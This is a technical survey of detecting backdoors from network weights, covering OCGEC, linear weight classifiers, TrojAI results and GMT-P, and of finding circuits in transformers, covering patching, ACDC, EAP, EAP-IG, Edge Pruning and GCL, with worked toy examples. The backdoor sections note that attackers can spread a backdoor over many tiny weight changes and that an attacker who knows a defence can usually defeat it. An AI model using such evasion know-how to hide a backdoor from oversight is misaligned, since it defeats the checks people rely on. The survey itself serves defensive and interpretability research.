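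*OCGEC* (Jiang, Yu and colleagues, 2023) tries to avoid the need for backdoored examples. Its graph has a node for each convolutional filter, with the filter's weights as features, and connects every filter to all filters in the next layer. A GNN learns to place the graphs of 2,048 clean networks inside a small sphere, and anything outside the sphere counts as backdoored. The abstract reports AUROC scores above 0.98, but only six of the 15 combinations of dataset and attack in the main results reach that level, and the lowest score is 0.859.

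Even these scores may be too high. Jiang and colleagues trained their clean networks on 2% of the data and the backdoored ones on 50%. On traffic signs, the clean networks were 45% accurate and the backdoored ones about 97%. If the clean test networks were also trained on only 2%, as the description suggests, the method could have succeeded by distinguishing well-trained networks from poorly trained ones. Jiang and colleagues also used the AUROC on the test set to decide when to stop training.

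The graphs in *OCGEC* can reveal a backdoor only through their node features. The edges carry no weights, and every filter connects to the whole next layer, so all networks of one architecture have identical edges. Message passing may help to combine the node features, but nobody has compared the method with a version that leaves message passing out.

### Detecting backdoors without a graph

Huster, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Solving Trojan Detection Competitions with Linear Weight Classification*, used logistic regression to estimate the probability that a network is backdoored. The method multiplies each selected weight by a learned coefficient, adds up the results, and converts the total into that probability. To select the weights, they picked the 25 weight tensors that best separated clean from backdoored networks, then the 1,000 most informative weights within them. If all the networks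 had started from the same pretrained model, they first subtracted that model's weights from each network's.

This method had an AUROC of 0.89 to 1.00 in five of six TrojAI competition rounds and 0.52 in the other. Each round had 120 to 288 labelled networks for training. The rounds covered image recognition, object detection, question answering and reinforcement learning.

Reordered neurons should cause problems for methods that use a plain list of weights, and they did when the networks had started from random weights. Huster and colleagues solved this by sorting the values in each tensor. In the small example network, the sorted first-layer weights are (−1, 1, 1, 2) whichever hidden neuron comes first. Sorting raised the AUROC from 0.54 to 0.87 for networks that recognise digits, and from 0.44 to 0.90 for vision transformers trained on traffic signs.

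Sorting also discards a lot of information. A network with h1 = ReLU(2·x1 + x2) and h2 = ReLU(x1 − x2) would give the same sorted list but compute a different function. Sorting can hurt performance on networks with a shared pretrained starting point, whose neurons probably stay in comparable positions. It lowered the AUROC from 1.00 to 0.80 for one group of ResNets.

The two methods have not been tested on the same data, since *DeBUGCN* used the first TrojAI round and Huster and colleagues used later ones. But there is no good evidence that finding backdoors requires a graph. Simple summaries of the weights are often enough, and sorting can deal with reordered neurons.

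This also casts some doubt on the comparison in the GMT experiments. The plain network was given unsorted weights from randomly initialised models, the same setting in which Huster and colleagues' unsorted classifier failed. DeepSets ignores the order of the weights, but it mixes the weights of all layers together. A fairer baseline would describe each matrix separately, for example by its sorted values or its singular values, which measure how strongly the matrix stretches inputs in different directions. Reordering rows and columns doesn't change the singular values, and a LoRA update might well change a few of them noticeably. Until someone tests such a baseline, it is unclear how much of GMT's large lead over the methods without a graph comes from the connections.

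A GNN does have the practical advantage of being able to learn from several architectures at once. Huster and colleagues needed a separate classifier for each. In a TrojAI round with nine combinations of task and architecture, they had about 23 training networks per classifier, and many of the classifiers did poorly.

The programme's final report, *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), describes other successful methods that do not use a graph. One team computed statistics such as means, norms and singular values, then passed them to standard classifiers. The classifiers' AUROC was 0.95 or higher in five of seven rounds, and 0.75 and 0.72 in the other two.

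Another method detects backdoors from the weights of the last layer alone. If a trigger sends any image to one class, the network has to map a much wider range of activations to that class than to the others, so the class's incoming weights tend to have an unusually large sum. Suppose the sums for five classes are 0.9, 1.0, 1.1, 1.2 and 4.2. Dixon's Q-test divides the gap between the outlier and its nearest neighbour by the whole range, which gives 3.0/3.3, or about 0.91. A value this close to 1 suggests a backdoor that targets the fifth class. *DeBUGCN* includes the same sums among its node features.

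### Similar networks and planted labels

All of these detectors learn from, or set their thresholds on, networks trained for the purpose, and they can fail on networks from elsewhere. In the round where Huster and colleagues' detector scored 0.52, the test networks had different triggers and a different distribution from the training networks. The only method with an AUROC above 0.8 in that round used trigger inversion, which searches for an input pattern that makes the network misbehave. But in a test on small clothing classifiers, the sorted version of Huster and colleagues' detector still scored 0.83 to 1.00 when trained on one type of trigger and tested on another.

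Reese and colleagues conclude that weight analysis works best on small models and much worse on large ones, where an attacker can spread a backdoor over many tiny changes. They are cautious about attributing this to size, because larger models also produce more features to learn from and often differ in architecture. They consider trigger inversion arguably the most successful approach of the programme, especially on larger models, though it takes far more computation.

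The labels are also imprecise, because "clean" means only that the experimenter did not plant a backdoor. Reese and colleagues found that networks can develop similar weaknesses by themselves, for instance by learning that cows always stand on grass. They also found that attackers may be able to exploit these "natural" trojans. There is no reason to expect a detector trained on planted backdoors to find them. Real attackers may also adapt, and Vartak and colleagues expect that an attacker who knows the details of a defence can almost always defeat it.

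A classifier that correctly labels a network as backdoored, even with 95% confidence, doesn't identify the trigger or show how the network responds to it. Trigger inversion, when it works, produces a pattern that anyone can add to an image to test the network's response.

### From a verdict to a location

Besides giving a verdict, GMT-P identifies the changed weights. This narrows the search, but less precisely than the scores suggest. LoRA changes nearly every entry of a matrix it is applied to, and Wolanowsky and colleagues chose at random which matrices to change. Each model had 24 candidates, four in each of its six blocks. The labels for millions of weights therefore amount to 24 yes-or-no answers, each covering a matrix of about 100,000 to 300,000 weights. The experiment doesn't test whether GMT-P could find a change to a few neurons within a matrix.

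If the original model is available, subtracting its weights from the modified model's weights shows exactly which ones changed. GMT-P is useful when the original is missing. In this experiment, the GNN did not have access to the original models, and each model started from its own random weights.

Neither method reveals what the change does. Fine-tuning the same matrices on medical advice and on insults would produce the same 24 labels.

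## Circuit graphs of attention heads and MLP layers

Researchers looking for the parts of a language model that produce a particular behaviour usually work with a graph whose nodes are whole attention heads and MLP layers. This graph is much smaller than the weight graph. They change values inside the running model to see which edges matter for that behaviour.

### From the residual stream to a graph

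Write o(i) for what component i adds to the residual stream, and o(0) for the token vectors at the start. If the components ran one after another, each would compute

o(i) = f_i( o(0) + o(1) + … + o(i−1) )

Each term in this sum is a potential edge from an earlier component to component i. Heads in the same layer run in parallel, so no edges join them. The edges have no trained weights, and each carries the sender's output vector to one receiver.

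Most circuit studies use GPT-2 small, a language model from 2019 with 12 layers, each containing 12 heads and one MLP. Its graph has 158 nodes: 144 heads, 12 MLPs, the token vectors and the final logits. Each head usually gets three separate inputs, for its queries, keys and values, because an earlier component may affect which tokens a head attends to without affecting what it copies from them. A head in the last layer can read from 144 earlier nodes, so it has 3 × 144 = 432 incoming edges. Across the whole graph, 31,320 edges lead to heads, 1,014 to MLPs and 157 to the logits. These add up to 32,491, the number Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov give in *Have Faith in Faithfulness* (2024).

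The number of edges grows roughly with the square of the number of components. *IBCircuit* (2026) reports 2,235,025 edges for GPT-2 XL, which has 1.5 billion parameters. These graphs have one node per head for the whole text. If each head gets a separate node at every token, as in *Position-aware Automatic Circuit Discovery* (2025), the graph for one short sentence has about 590,000 edges in GPT-2 small and about 25.7 million in Llama-3-8B.

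### Activation patching

Activation patching needs two inputs, a clean one that produces the behaviour and an alternative that does not. In a standard test called indirect object identification (IOI), one clean prompt is "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave an apple to", which the model should continue with "Mary". Hanna and colleagues make the alternative by replacing the second "John" with a third name, so that "Mary" and "John" are about equally likely to come next. They measure the behaviour as the logit for "Mary" minus the logit for "John".

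For the small network, the clean input is (2, 1) and the alternative input is (0, 1). We patch h1 by running the network on the clean input with h1 set to its value on the alternative input.

| Run | h1 | h2 | y | Change in y |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean input (2, 1) | 3 | 3 | 6 | |
| Alternative input (0, 1) | 0 | 1 | −1 | −7 |
| Clean input, h1 patched | 0 | 3 | −3 | −9 |
| Clean input, h2 patched | 3 | 1 | 8 | +2 |

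The two effects, −9 and +2, sum to the full change of −7. They add up here because y is a weighted sum of h1 and h2, but patching effects don't add up in general. Suppose the alternative were (0, 4). Patching either the edge from x1 to h1 or the edge from x2 to h1 alone would turn h1 off and change y by −9. Patching both would also change y by −9, not −18.

Patching an edge is more selective than patching a node, because only one receiver gets the alternative value. In a transformer, the input to component v becomes

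Σ [ k(u, v) · o(u) + (1 − k(u, v)) · o′(u) ], summed over the earlier components u

where o′(u) is the output of u on the alternative prompt, and k(u, v) is 1 if we keep the edge and 0 if we patch it. To test a circuit, one sets k to 1 for its edges and 0 for all others. Its faithfulness is often measured as the share of the change from the alternative output to the clean output that the circuit restores.

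The circuit found depends heavily on the choice of alternative input. With (0, 1), patching either edge from x2 has no effect, because x2 is 1 in both inputs. The circuit would leave out x2, even though h1 and h2 both depend on it. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues make the same point about language models in *MIB* (2025), a benchmark for interpretability methods. They note that if the alternative IOI prompt swaps in a random name, the task becomes choosing the right name over a random one.

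### Removing edges one at a time

In *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023), Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues automated the search for circuits, which researchers had been doing by hand. Their algorithm, ACDC, starts with the whole graph and works backwards from the output. At each node, it patches the incoming edges one at a time and measures the KL divergence between the model's original next-token probabilities and the new ones. If patching an edge raises the divergence by less than a threshold τ, ACDC leaves that edge patched for the rest of the search. Otherwise it restores the edge.

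On the small network, we can use the distance of y from 6 instead of the divergence. With τ = 3, ACDC first patches the edge from h2 to y. The distance rises from 0 to 2, which is an increase of less than τ, so ACDC removes the edge. Patching the edge from h1 as well would raise the distance from 2 to 7, an increase of more than τ, so ACDC keeps that edge. After ACDC tests the edges from the inputs, only the path x1 → h1 → y remains, and the output is 8.

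With τ = 6, the result depends on the order in which ACDC tests the edges. If it tests h2 first, the distance rises by 2 and then by 5, so ACDC removes both edges and the circuit is empty. If it tests h1 first, the distance rises by 9, so ACDC keeps that edge. Conmy and colleagues found that the order affected their results in one experiment.

One test of ACDC used prompts like "The war lasted from 1517 to 15", which the model should continue with a number above 17. ACDC kept 68 of GPT-2 small's roughly 32,000 edges, all of which earlier manual work had identified. ACDC did less well on IOI, where some heads lower the score of the correct answer. It found these heads only with very small thresholds. On two tiny transformers compiled from known programs, ACDC performed poorly when it patched in values from another input, but recovered the circuits perfectly when it patched in zeros.

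ACDC is also slow, since it has to run the model again for every edge it tests.

### Estimating all the effects at once

Edge attribution patching (EAP) replaces these runs with an estimate based on gradients. Syed, Rager and Conmy describe it in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (2023). The score of an edge from u to v is

( o′(u) − o(u) ) · (gradient of the behaviour measure with respect to v's input)

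The first factor is how much the signal on the edge would change, and the second is how strongly the output responds to a small change there. One forward pass on each input gives all the differences, and one backward pass gives all the gradients. Each pair of prompts therefore takes three passes, however many edges the graph has.

The estimate assumes that the output changes at a constant rate, which fails when a ReLU's input crosses 0. In the small network, patching the edge from x1 to h1 lowers the total at h1 by 4, from 3 to −1. The gradient of y with respect to that total is 3 on the clean input, so EAP predicts a change of −12. But the ReLU stops h1 from going below 0, so h1 falls by only 3 and the true effect is −9.

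The opposite error can be worse. If (0, 1) is the clean input and (2, 1) the alternative, h1 starts out inactive and its gradient is 0. EAP then gives the edge from x1 to h1 a score of 0, although patching it raises y by 9. EAP also can't use KL divergence as its measure, because the divergence is at its minimum of 0 when nothing has been patched, so every gradient is 0.

On a task about completing Python documentation, Syed and colleagues found only a weak relationship between EAP scores and true patching effects, with an R² of 0.27. Yet EAP matched circuits found by hand better than ACDC did on two of three tasks. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) explains that the ranking of the edges matters more than the exact sizes of their effects. Both Syed and colleagues and Conmy and colleagues acknowledge, however, that the circuits found by hand are an imperfect standard.

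### Averaging the gradient along a path

Hanna and colleagues' EAP-IG (EAP with integrated gradients) keeps the first factor of the score but averages the gradient over several inputs between the alternative input and the clean one. For a language model, these intermediate inputs are mixtures of the two prompts' token vectors.

With five steps from (0, 1) to (2, 1), x1 takes the values 0.4, 0.8, 1.2, 1.6 and 2. At 0.4, h1 is inactive and the gradient is 0. At the other four values, the gradient is 3, so the average is 2.4 and the score is −4 · 2.4 = −9.6. With more steps, the score approaches the true value of −9.

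| Edge | True effect of patching | EAP | EAP-IG, five steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| x1 → h1 | −9 | −12 | −9.6 |
| x1 → h2 | +2 | +2 | +2 |
| x2 → h1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| x2 → h2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| h1 → y | −9 | −9 | −9 |
| h2 → y | +2 | +2 | +2 |

With the two inputs swapped, five steps give 7.2 for the edge from x1 to h1, which is below 9 but much closer to it than EAP's 0.

Hanna and colleagues compared the methods on six tasks with GPT-2 small. The methods differed most on two tasks, one of which was subject-verb agreement. There, EAP's circuits were completely unfaithful until they had 1,000 edges, partly because EAP missed the edge from the token vectors to the first MLP, which EAP-IG scored highly. On IOI, circuits from both gradient methods levelled off at a faithfulness of about 0.6 when scored by logit difference, while circuits built from true patching effects quickly passed 0.8.

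EAP-IG's errors are consistently smaller than EAP's in the small network. In a real model, Hanna and colleagues found that its estimates were about as far from the true effects as EAP's, but it was better at identifying the few dozen most important edges. Averaging the gradients at the two endpoints worked as well as EAP-IG on every task except verb agreement.

EAP-IG gives every step equal weight in its average, even if a component's output changes much more during some steps than others. In the small network, for example, h1 stays at 0 for the first quarter of the path. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (Wu, Tonin and Cevher, 2026) introduces a newer variant, CEAP, which instead multiplies each gradient by the change in the component's output during that step. CEAP's circuits are about as faithful as EAP-IG's and often more stable when the prompts change.

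### Learning which edges to keep

All these gradient methods score each edge as if the others stayed in place. Edge Pruning, which Bhaskar, Wettig and colleagues introduced in *Finding Transformer Circuits with Edge Pruning* (2024), searches for a good set of edges instead. It allows k(u, v) in the patching formula to take any value from 0 to 1. At 0.5, for example, the edge carries an even mixture of the clean and alternative signals. Training adjusts all these values together, while the model's weights stay fixed. The training loss combines the KL divergence from the full model with a penalty that pushes the number of kept edges towards a target. After training, values above a threshold such as 0.5 become 1 and the rest become 0.

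The method needs a lot of memory. An ordinary transformer can store the residual stream as a running total, but here each component reads a different mixture of earlier outputs, so the program has to store each output separately.

Bhaskar and colleagues timed three circuit-finding methods on the IOI task with GPT-2 small, using one H100 GPU. Each method's circuit left out about 96.6% of the edges.

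| Method | Time, 200 examples | KL divergence, 200 examples | Time, 100,000 examples | KL divergence, 100,000 examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACDC | 5.2 hours | 0.92 | too slow to run | |
| EAP | 21 seconds | 3.47 | 3.4 hours | 3.78 |
| Edge Pruning | 46 minutes | 0.25 | 51 minutes | 0.20 |

Choosing between the two names at random would give a divergence of about 0.69, so only Edge Pruning did better than chance. The comparison somewhat favours Edge Pruning because it trains on this same divergence, which EAP cannot use. Edge Pruning's running time hardly changes because Bhaskar and colleagues kept the number of training steps fixed. The test did not include EAP-IG, which would take about five times as long as EAP.

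Edge Pruning also found circuits in CodeLlama-13B, a model with 3.87 million edges, using 32 H100 GPUs. The task was to evaluate Boolean expressions such as "(not False) and True". With instructions in the prompt, a circuit of 1,041 edges was 79% accurate, compared with 82% for the full model. With worked examples instead, a circuit of 1,464 edges was 87% accurate, compared with 89% for the full model. Despite the similar accuracies, each circuit's answers differed from the full model's on about a tenth of the prompts.

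### Where the methods stand

EAP-IG is the usual reference point. Mueller and colleagues found that it performed best on average across four tasks and four language models, and Wu and colleagues still call it the state of the art. *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation* (2026) uses it alongside ACDC and Edge Pruning.

Exact patching does not always beat estimates of it in benchmark results. Mueller and colleagues measured how far circuits of many sizes were from perfect faithfulness, so 0 is best and random circuits score about 0.7. On IOI, exact patching of every edge scored 0.02 with GPT-2 small but 0.49 with Qwen-2.5 (0.5 billion parameters). EAP-IG scored 0.03 with GPT-2 small and 0.02 with Qwen-2.5. Exact patching was so slow that they ran it on fewer examples, which may explain the poor result. It also tests each edge separately, so its results can fail to predict the effect of patching thousands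 of edges together.

Combining methods has brought some further gains. Arad, Belinkov and colleagues report the results of an open competition on this benchmark in *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025). One team started Edge Pruning from EAP-IG scores and averaged the result with three gradient methods. This lowered the distance score from 0.08 to 0.04 on multiple-choice questions with Qwen-2.5, but did not change it on IOI.

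According to *Multi-Granular Node Pruning for Causal Circuit Discovery* (2025), EAP is the fastest method but uses an extremely large amount of memory. The paper's own method saves memory by pruning nodes instead of edges. *IBCircuit* does not use alternative prompts and optimises the whole circuit at once. Its results on GPT-2 XL are comparable to EAP's.

These methods start from scratch for every new behaviour. *MechRL* (2026) tries to avoid this by training a reusable policy for removing edges. The methods also don't explain what the parts of a circuit do. *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (2026) notes that explaining them still largely requires people.

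### From scores to a circuit

EAP and EAP-IG give every edge a score. Researchers can then keep all edges that score above a threshold, or the k edges with the highest scores. Hanna and colleagues got more faithful circuits from a greedy search, which starts at the output and repeatedly adds the highest-scoring edge that leads into a node already in the circuit. They then delete any node that has no incoming edges or no outgoing edges, since it cannot pass on a clean signal.

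With the EAP scores in the table above, the top two edges of the small network form the path x1 → h1 → y, which outputs 8. Adding the edge from h2 to y doesn't change the output, because h2 still receives the alternative value of x1. The output returns to 6 only when the edge from x1 to h2 is also added. In the verb task, the same problem caused the deletion step to remove every edge from EAP's circuits of 100 and 200 edges.

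The two-edge circuit also overshoots. It restores 9 units, although the gap between −1 and 6 is only 7, which gives a faithfulness of 1.29. This happens because the circuit leaves out h2, which lowers the output. Selecting edges by absolute score helps keep such opposing parts, while selecting only the edges that support the behaviour excludes them by design.

The threshold also removes edges with small effects. A thousand edges that each change the logit difference by 0.001 could all be removed, though together they might change it by 1. Hanna and colleagues look for circuits with 1% to 2% of the edges that recover at least 85% of the model's performance, so they accept losing up to 15% of it.

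A better selection procedure helps only a little. In *BlackboxNLP-2025 MIB Shared Task* (2025), Nikankin, Arad and colleagues replaced the greedy search with integer programming, which finds the connected set of edges with the highest total score. They also required a minimum share of the edges to support the behaviour. On IOI, the distance score improved from 0.031 to 0.029 for GPT-2 small but worsened from 0.066 to 0.076 for the 2-billion-parameter Gemma-2. The integer program found edge sets with much higher total scores than the greedy search did, so Nikankin and colleagues suspect that the scores are the weak point. In GPT-2 small, 9.1% of the edges had positive scores on some samples of IOI prompts and negative scores on others.

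### Circuits for one prompt

Most circuits describe a whole task, so researchers average each edge's score over hundreds or thousands of prompts. This lowers the scores of edges that score highly by chance on only a few prompts. But the average may not describe what the model does on any particular prompt. If an edge has an effect of +2 on half the prompts and −2 on the other half, its average is 0. Wu and colleagues found that on the verb task, GPT-2 small used almost entirely different circuits for two groups of sentence patterns.

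In *Query Circuits* (2026), Wu and Barez look for the circuit behind the answer to a single prompt. Applying EAP-IG to one prompt at a time works poorly. With 1,000 edges of GPT-2 small, circuits for single IOI prompts recovered less than 50% of the model's performance on average, while a circuit for the whole task recovered about 65%. On astronomy questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam for language models, EAP-IG had to include about a quarter of all edges in a 1-billion-parameter model to beat random selection.

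They solve this by generating nine paraphrases of the prompt, building a circuit from each of the ten versions, and keeping the one that best reproduces the model's answer to the original. They score a circuit by dividing the distance between its output and the model's by the gap between the clean and alternative outputs, then subtracting the result from 1, with a minimum score of 0. The two-edge circuit above is off by 2 with a gap of 7, so it would score 0.71. Unlike the usual faithfulness ratio, this score falls when a circuit overshoots the model's output.

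On MMLU, the selected circuits scored 0.6 on average with 5,000 edges, or 1.3% of the model's edges. Without paraphrases, EAP-IG needed about 200,000 edges to do as well. Averaging the edge scores over the paraphrases didn't help, perhaps because this lowered the scores of edges that mattered only for the original wording.

Some of this gain is a selection effect. The winning circuit is the best of ten on the same prompt used to score it, so adding paraphrases can never lower the result. Two further findings suggest that the method does more than pick circuits that score well by chance. For one IOI prompt, Wu and Barez compared the circuits from its different wordings with the circuit for the whole task. Each circuit had 500 edges, and all of them shared 66, far more than chance would produce. They also tested 32 prompts on which GPT-2 small strongly favoured a stereotypical pronoun. Turning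 off gender-related features found in the best circuit for each prompt reduced the bias by 0.81 logits on average, compared with 0.23 for features from the worst circuit.

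## Graph neural networks that locate circuits

Tan and colleagues train a GNN on small transformers whose circuits they already know, then use it to score the edges of transformers outside its training set. Their method, Graph Circuit Learning (GCL), avoids searching from scratch for every new behaviour.

Their main argument for a GNN is that the effect of patching one edge can depend on whether another edge is also patched. They define the interaction between two edges as the effect of patching both, minus the sum of the separate effects. In the earlier example where patching either edge into h1 had the same effect as patching both, the interaction is −9 − (−18) = 9. A single score per edge can't represent this interaction, but a GNN can at least use information about one edge when it scores the other.

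Tan and colleagues prove that if a component responds smoothly, two small changes d1 and d2 to its input interact by about d1ᵀ·Q·d2, where Q contains the second derivatives of the behaviour measure. The formula would miss the interaction at h1, because y is linear near the clean input, so Q is 0 there. The proof shows how interactions can arise, but not how large they are in a real transformer.

### Turning pathways into nodes

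GCL starts from the graph of attention heads and MLP layers. It runs the transformer on a clean prompt and an alternative one, computes gradients on the clean prompt, and gives every edge six features. For the edge from x1 to h1, with clean input (2, 1) and alternative input (0, 1), they are:

| Feature | Value |
|---|---|
| Sender's value, clean input | 2 |
| Sender's value, alternative input | 0 |
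| Message along the edge, clean input | 4 |
| Message along the edge, alternative input | 0 |
| Gradient at the receiver's input | 3 |
| The same gradient carried back through the edge's weight | 6 |

In a transformer, each of these is a vector, and the edge's weight becomes a matrix that combines how the sender writes to the residual stream with how the receiver reads from it.

The features contain everything needed to compute an EAP score. The message changes by −4, and multiplying this by the gradient of 3 gives −12, the score EAP gave this edge earlier. GCL could therefore match EAP by learning to do this calculation for each edge, without using the rest of the graph.

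In the version that Tan and colleagues selected, each edge of the transformer's graph becomes a node of a new graph, the line graph. Two nodes are neighbours if one's edge leads into the component that the other's edge leaves. The small network's line graph has six nodes and four connections. The nodes for x1 → h1 and x2 → h1 are not neighbours, but both connect to the node for h1 → y. Since messages travel both ways, information can pass between the nodes for x1 → h1 and x2 → h1 in two rounds.

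Transformers of different widths have feature vectors of different lengths, so a small attention module first converts every vector to a fixed length. The GNN then runs separately for each token position and each pair of prompts. GCL pools the results and estimates the probability that each pathway belongs to the circuit.

### Training and test cases

The labels come from transformers with planted circuits, most of them from the benchmark *InterpBench* (Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues, 2024). A compiler turns a short program into a transformer, so the program determines the circuit. A second transformer then learns to use the same circuit with more natural-looking weights. Tan and colleagues tried to add 30 cases of their own, each with one model and one task, but ended up with eight because 21 of the trained models failed to reproduce their program's behaviour and one program took too long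 to compile.

The combined collection had 92 cases, but 48 of them duplicated circuits in other cases. After removing these and three others, Tan and colleagues used 25 cases for training and 16 for the final test. They kept related cases on the same side of the split, such as those whose programs were identical after renaming the variables or whose circuits had the same shape. The 25 training cases form only seven groups of related cases, so the GNN had few distinct examples to learn from. The test is also demanding because its largest graph has 1,520 edges, compared with 262 in training. Both graphs are far smaller than that of GPT-2 small, which has 32,491 edges.

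For a graph with m edges, the training loss is

−(1/m) · Σ [ c · y(e) · log p(e) + (1 − y(e)) · log(1 − p(e)) ]

where y(e) is 1 if edge e belongs to the circuit and 0 otherwise, and p(e) is the GNN's estimate. The factor c is the number of edges outside the circuit divided by the number inside, with a minimum of 1. If 5% of the edges belong to the circuit, each of them counts 19 times as much as an edge outside it. Without this factor, the GNN could get a low loss by giving every edge a low probability. For an attention head, the selected version takes the highest of the query, key and value scores and applies the loss to that.

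Tan and colleagues compared 46 designs by cross-validation on the training cases, training on some groups and checking the result on the others. The design they selected had a median AUROC of 0.946 on the test cases. Another design reached 0.962, but they did not use test scores to choose the design, so 0.946 is a fair estimate for cases of this kind.

### How well it finds the planted edges

Without message passing, the median falls from 0.946 to 0.926. An adapted version of PGExplainer, a method for explaining GNNs, reaches 0.950, and EAP-IG has the highest median. These scores come from circuits of ten fixed sizes. Tan and colleagues also computed AUROC over all thresholds and checked how many planted edges each method finds in a circuit no larger than the planted one.

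| Method | Median AUROC, all thresholds | Median precision | Median recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| GCL | 0.945 | 0.534 | 0.462 |
| GCL without message passing | 0.858 | 0.381 | 0.300 |
| Adapted PGExplainer | 0.887 | 0.500 | 0.487 |
| ACDC | 0.979 | 0.708 | 0.562 |
| EAP | 0.960 | 0.600 | 0.586 |
| EAP-IG | 0.975 | 0.583 | 0.583 |

Precision is the share of selected edges that belong to the planted circuit, and recall is the share of planted edges that the method selects. GCL finds less than half of the planted edges in the median case, despite its high AUROC. The median circuit contains 5.7% of the graph's edges, so a method can rank most of the other edges correctly and still put many wrong ones at the top.

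GCL does not clearly save time either. Once trained, it needs about as much transformer computation as EAP, and it also has to run the GNN. It avoids ACDC's long series of tests, but the older methods are usually more accurate on these small models.

### Edge features or connections?

The version without message passing achieves more than 95% of GCL's improvement over guessing. The remaining gap of 0.020 is not much larger than the standard deviation across training runs, which was about 0.014 for each version. Most of GCL's success therefore comes from the features of individual edges.

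Message passing seems to matter more for the top-ranked edges. It raises median precision from 0.381 to 0.534 and median recall from 0.300 to 0.462. The AUROC gap over all thresholds is also larger, at 0.087, but cross-validation selected a different GNN for that comparison, so the change of measure does not explain the whole difference.

A GNN might benefit from any exchange of information, so a gain from message passing does not prove that the transformer's wiring is useful. Tan and colleagues tested this on the original graph, whose nodes are heads and MLP layers, by connecting every node to every other. The table gives the median AUROC on the test cases for five kinds of graph learner, all trained with one combined score per head connection.

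| Graph learner | No connections | All possible connections | Real connections |
|---|---|---|---|
| DirGraphConv | 0.905 | 0.940 | 0.944 |
| DirGCN | 0.936 | 0.937 | 0.962 |
| DirSAGE | 0.925 | 0.937 | 0.942 |
| DirGAT | 0.947 | 0.955 | 0.953 |
| DAGformer | 0.889 | 0.935 | 0.862 |

The first four are GNNs that combine messages in different ways, while DAGformer is a transformer adapted to directed graphs. Only DirGCN does much better with the real connections than with all possible ones. For DirGraphConv and DirSAGE, using all possible connections gives most of the benefit of using the real ones, and DAGformer does worse with the real connections than with none. The evidence that exchanging information helps is therefore stronger than the evidence that the exchange has to follow the transformer's real connections.

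Even with the connections removed from the GNN, the control keeps some information about the wiring, because the gradient at a component's input depends on every path from there to the output, and the messages depend on everything computed earlier. The gap of 0.020 therefore measures what message passing adds to features that already reflect the rest of the network.

### Adapting PGExplainer

*Parameterized Explainer for Graph Neural Network* (Luo, Cheng and colleagues, 2020) introduced PGExplainer, which looks for the part of an input graph that a trained GNN relies on. If a GNN predicts whether a molecule causes mutations, for example, PGExplainer looks for a small set of chemical bonds that leads the GNN to the same prediction as the whole molecule. In the paper's example, it picks out the nitro groups, which chemists already knew could make such molecules mutagenic.

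A graph with M edges has 2^M possible subsets, far too many to test. PGExplainer instead trains a small network to give each edge a score ω, based on the GNN's states for the two nodes it joins. It then draws a random number ε between 0 and 1 for each edge and computes how much of the edge to keep:

k = σ( (ln ε − ln(1 − ε) + ω) / t )

The function σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and t is a temperature. With ω = 2 and t = 1, drawing ε = 0.5 gives k = 0.88, and ε = 0.1 gives k = 0.45. Lowering t to 0.1 changes k to almost 1 in the first case and to 0.12 in the second. A low temperature therefore keeps or removes the edge almost fully, but k still changes smoothly with ω, so gradient-based training works.

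The GNN runs on the partly masked graph, and training adjusts the scoring network until the prediction matches the original one. Penalties push training towards small explanations and values of k near 0 or 1. Because all edges share one scoring network, PGExplainer can explain a new graph without further training.

Tan and colleagues' version replaces the GNN with the transformer. The small network scores each edge from the weights that connect its two components, and a masked edge carries the signal from the alternative prompt. The small network is trained to preserve the transformer's output on the clean prompt. This training needs no circuit labels, although Tan and colleagues used the labels of the 25 training cases to choose the method's settings. Every model and task needs a newly trained scoring network, so this version loses the original method's main advantage.

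The adapted PGExplainer uses no message passing. It scores edges one at a time but applies the whole mask in a single run of the transformer, so interactions between edges affect the training loss. Edge Pruning works similarly, except that it doesn't use a shared network to produce the mask. PGExplainer reaches a median AUROC of 0.950, so a method can do about as well as GCL without message passing. But this result depends on how AUROC is computed, since PGExplainer falls well below GCL when AUROC covers all thresholds.

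### Where the labels come from

One could train GCL on circuits that ACDC or EAP had found in ordinary language models. The GNN would then also learn those methods' mistakes, and repeating them would raise its score on a test that used similar labels.

Some of the mistakes are systematic. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, study OR gates, their term for circuits in which either of two components is enough to produce the behaviour. Suppose y = min(1, h1 + h2), where h1 and h2 are both 1 on the clean input and 0 on the alternative. Patching either one alone leaves y at 1, but patching both lowers it to 0. EAP gives both edges a score of 0, because a small change to either has no effect. ACDC removes whichever edge it tests first and keeps the other.

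A GNN trained on ACDC's result would learn that one of these edges belongs to the circuit and the other does not. If the two components do exactly the same thing, all six of GCL's features could be identical for both edges. In that case, the GNN could not use them to predict which edge ACDC happened to test first.

The reverse test finds both edges. It starts from the alternative input and restores one clean value at a time, so restoring h1 alone raises y from 0 to 1. But this test fails when the behaviour depends on two components together, because restoring only one of them does nothing. Chen and colleagues therefore combine the two tests. An edge that matters only in the usual test belongs to an AND gate, one that matters only in the reverse test belongs to an OR gate, and one that matters in both contributes separately. Labels from the combined method should have fewer gaps than those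 from either test alone.

Planted circuits avoid the problem because the program determines the labels. But a GNN trained on them may learn patterns that don't hold in ordinary models. Gupta and colleagues note that each of their transformers is very small and does only one task, whereas a language model does many tasks with the same components. They also found very small gradients in their models, possibly because training continued until the models passed every intervention test. Gradients make up two of GCL's six features, so the GNN's inputs could be quite different for a model with ordinary gradients. The planted models also have no normalisation layers, which in an ordinary transformer rescale the messages by an amount that depends on the input.

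Gupta and colleagues suggest that even the planted labels may not be entirely correct, because setting components outside the planted circuit to zero sometimes changed the output. However, replacing the same components with their average values did not change the output, and researchers widely regard setting values to zero as an unreliable test.

Learning to find planted edges also differs from learning to preserve behaviour. GCL and edge-wise Subnetwork Probing, which learns a mask much as Edge Pruning does, had comparable AUROC scores, but GCL was farther from perfect faithfulness on Mueller and colleagues' measure (0.179 versus 0.047). Tan and colleagues suggest training GCL on both goals, and they limit their conclusions to models with planted circuits.

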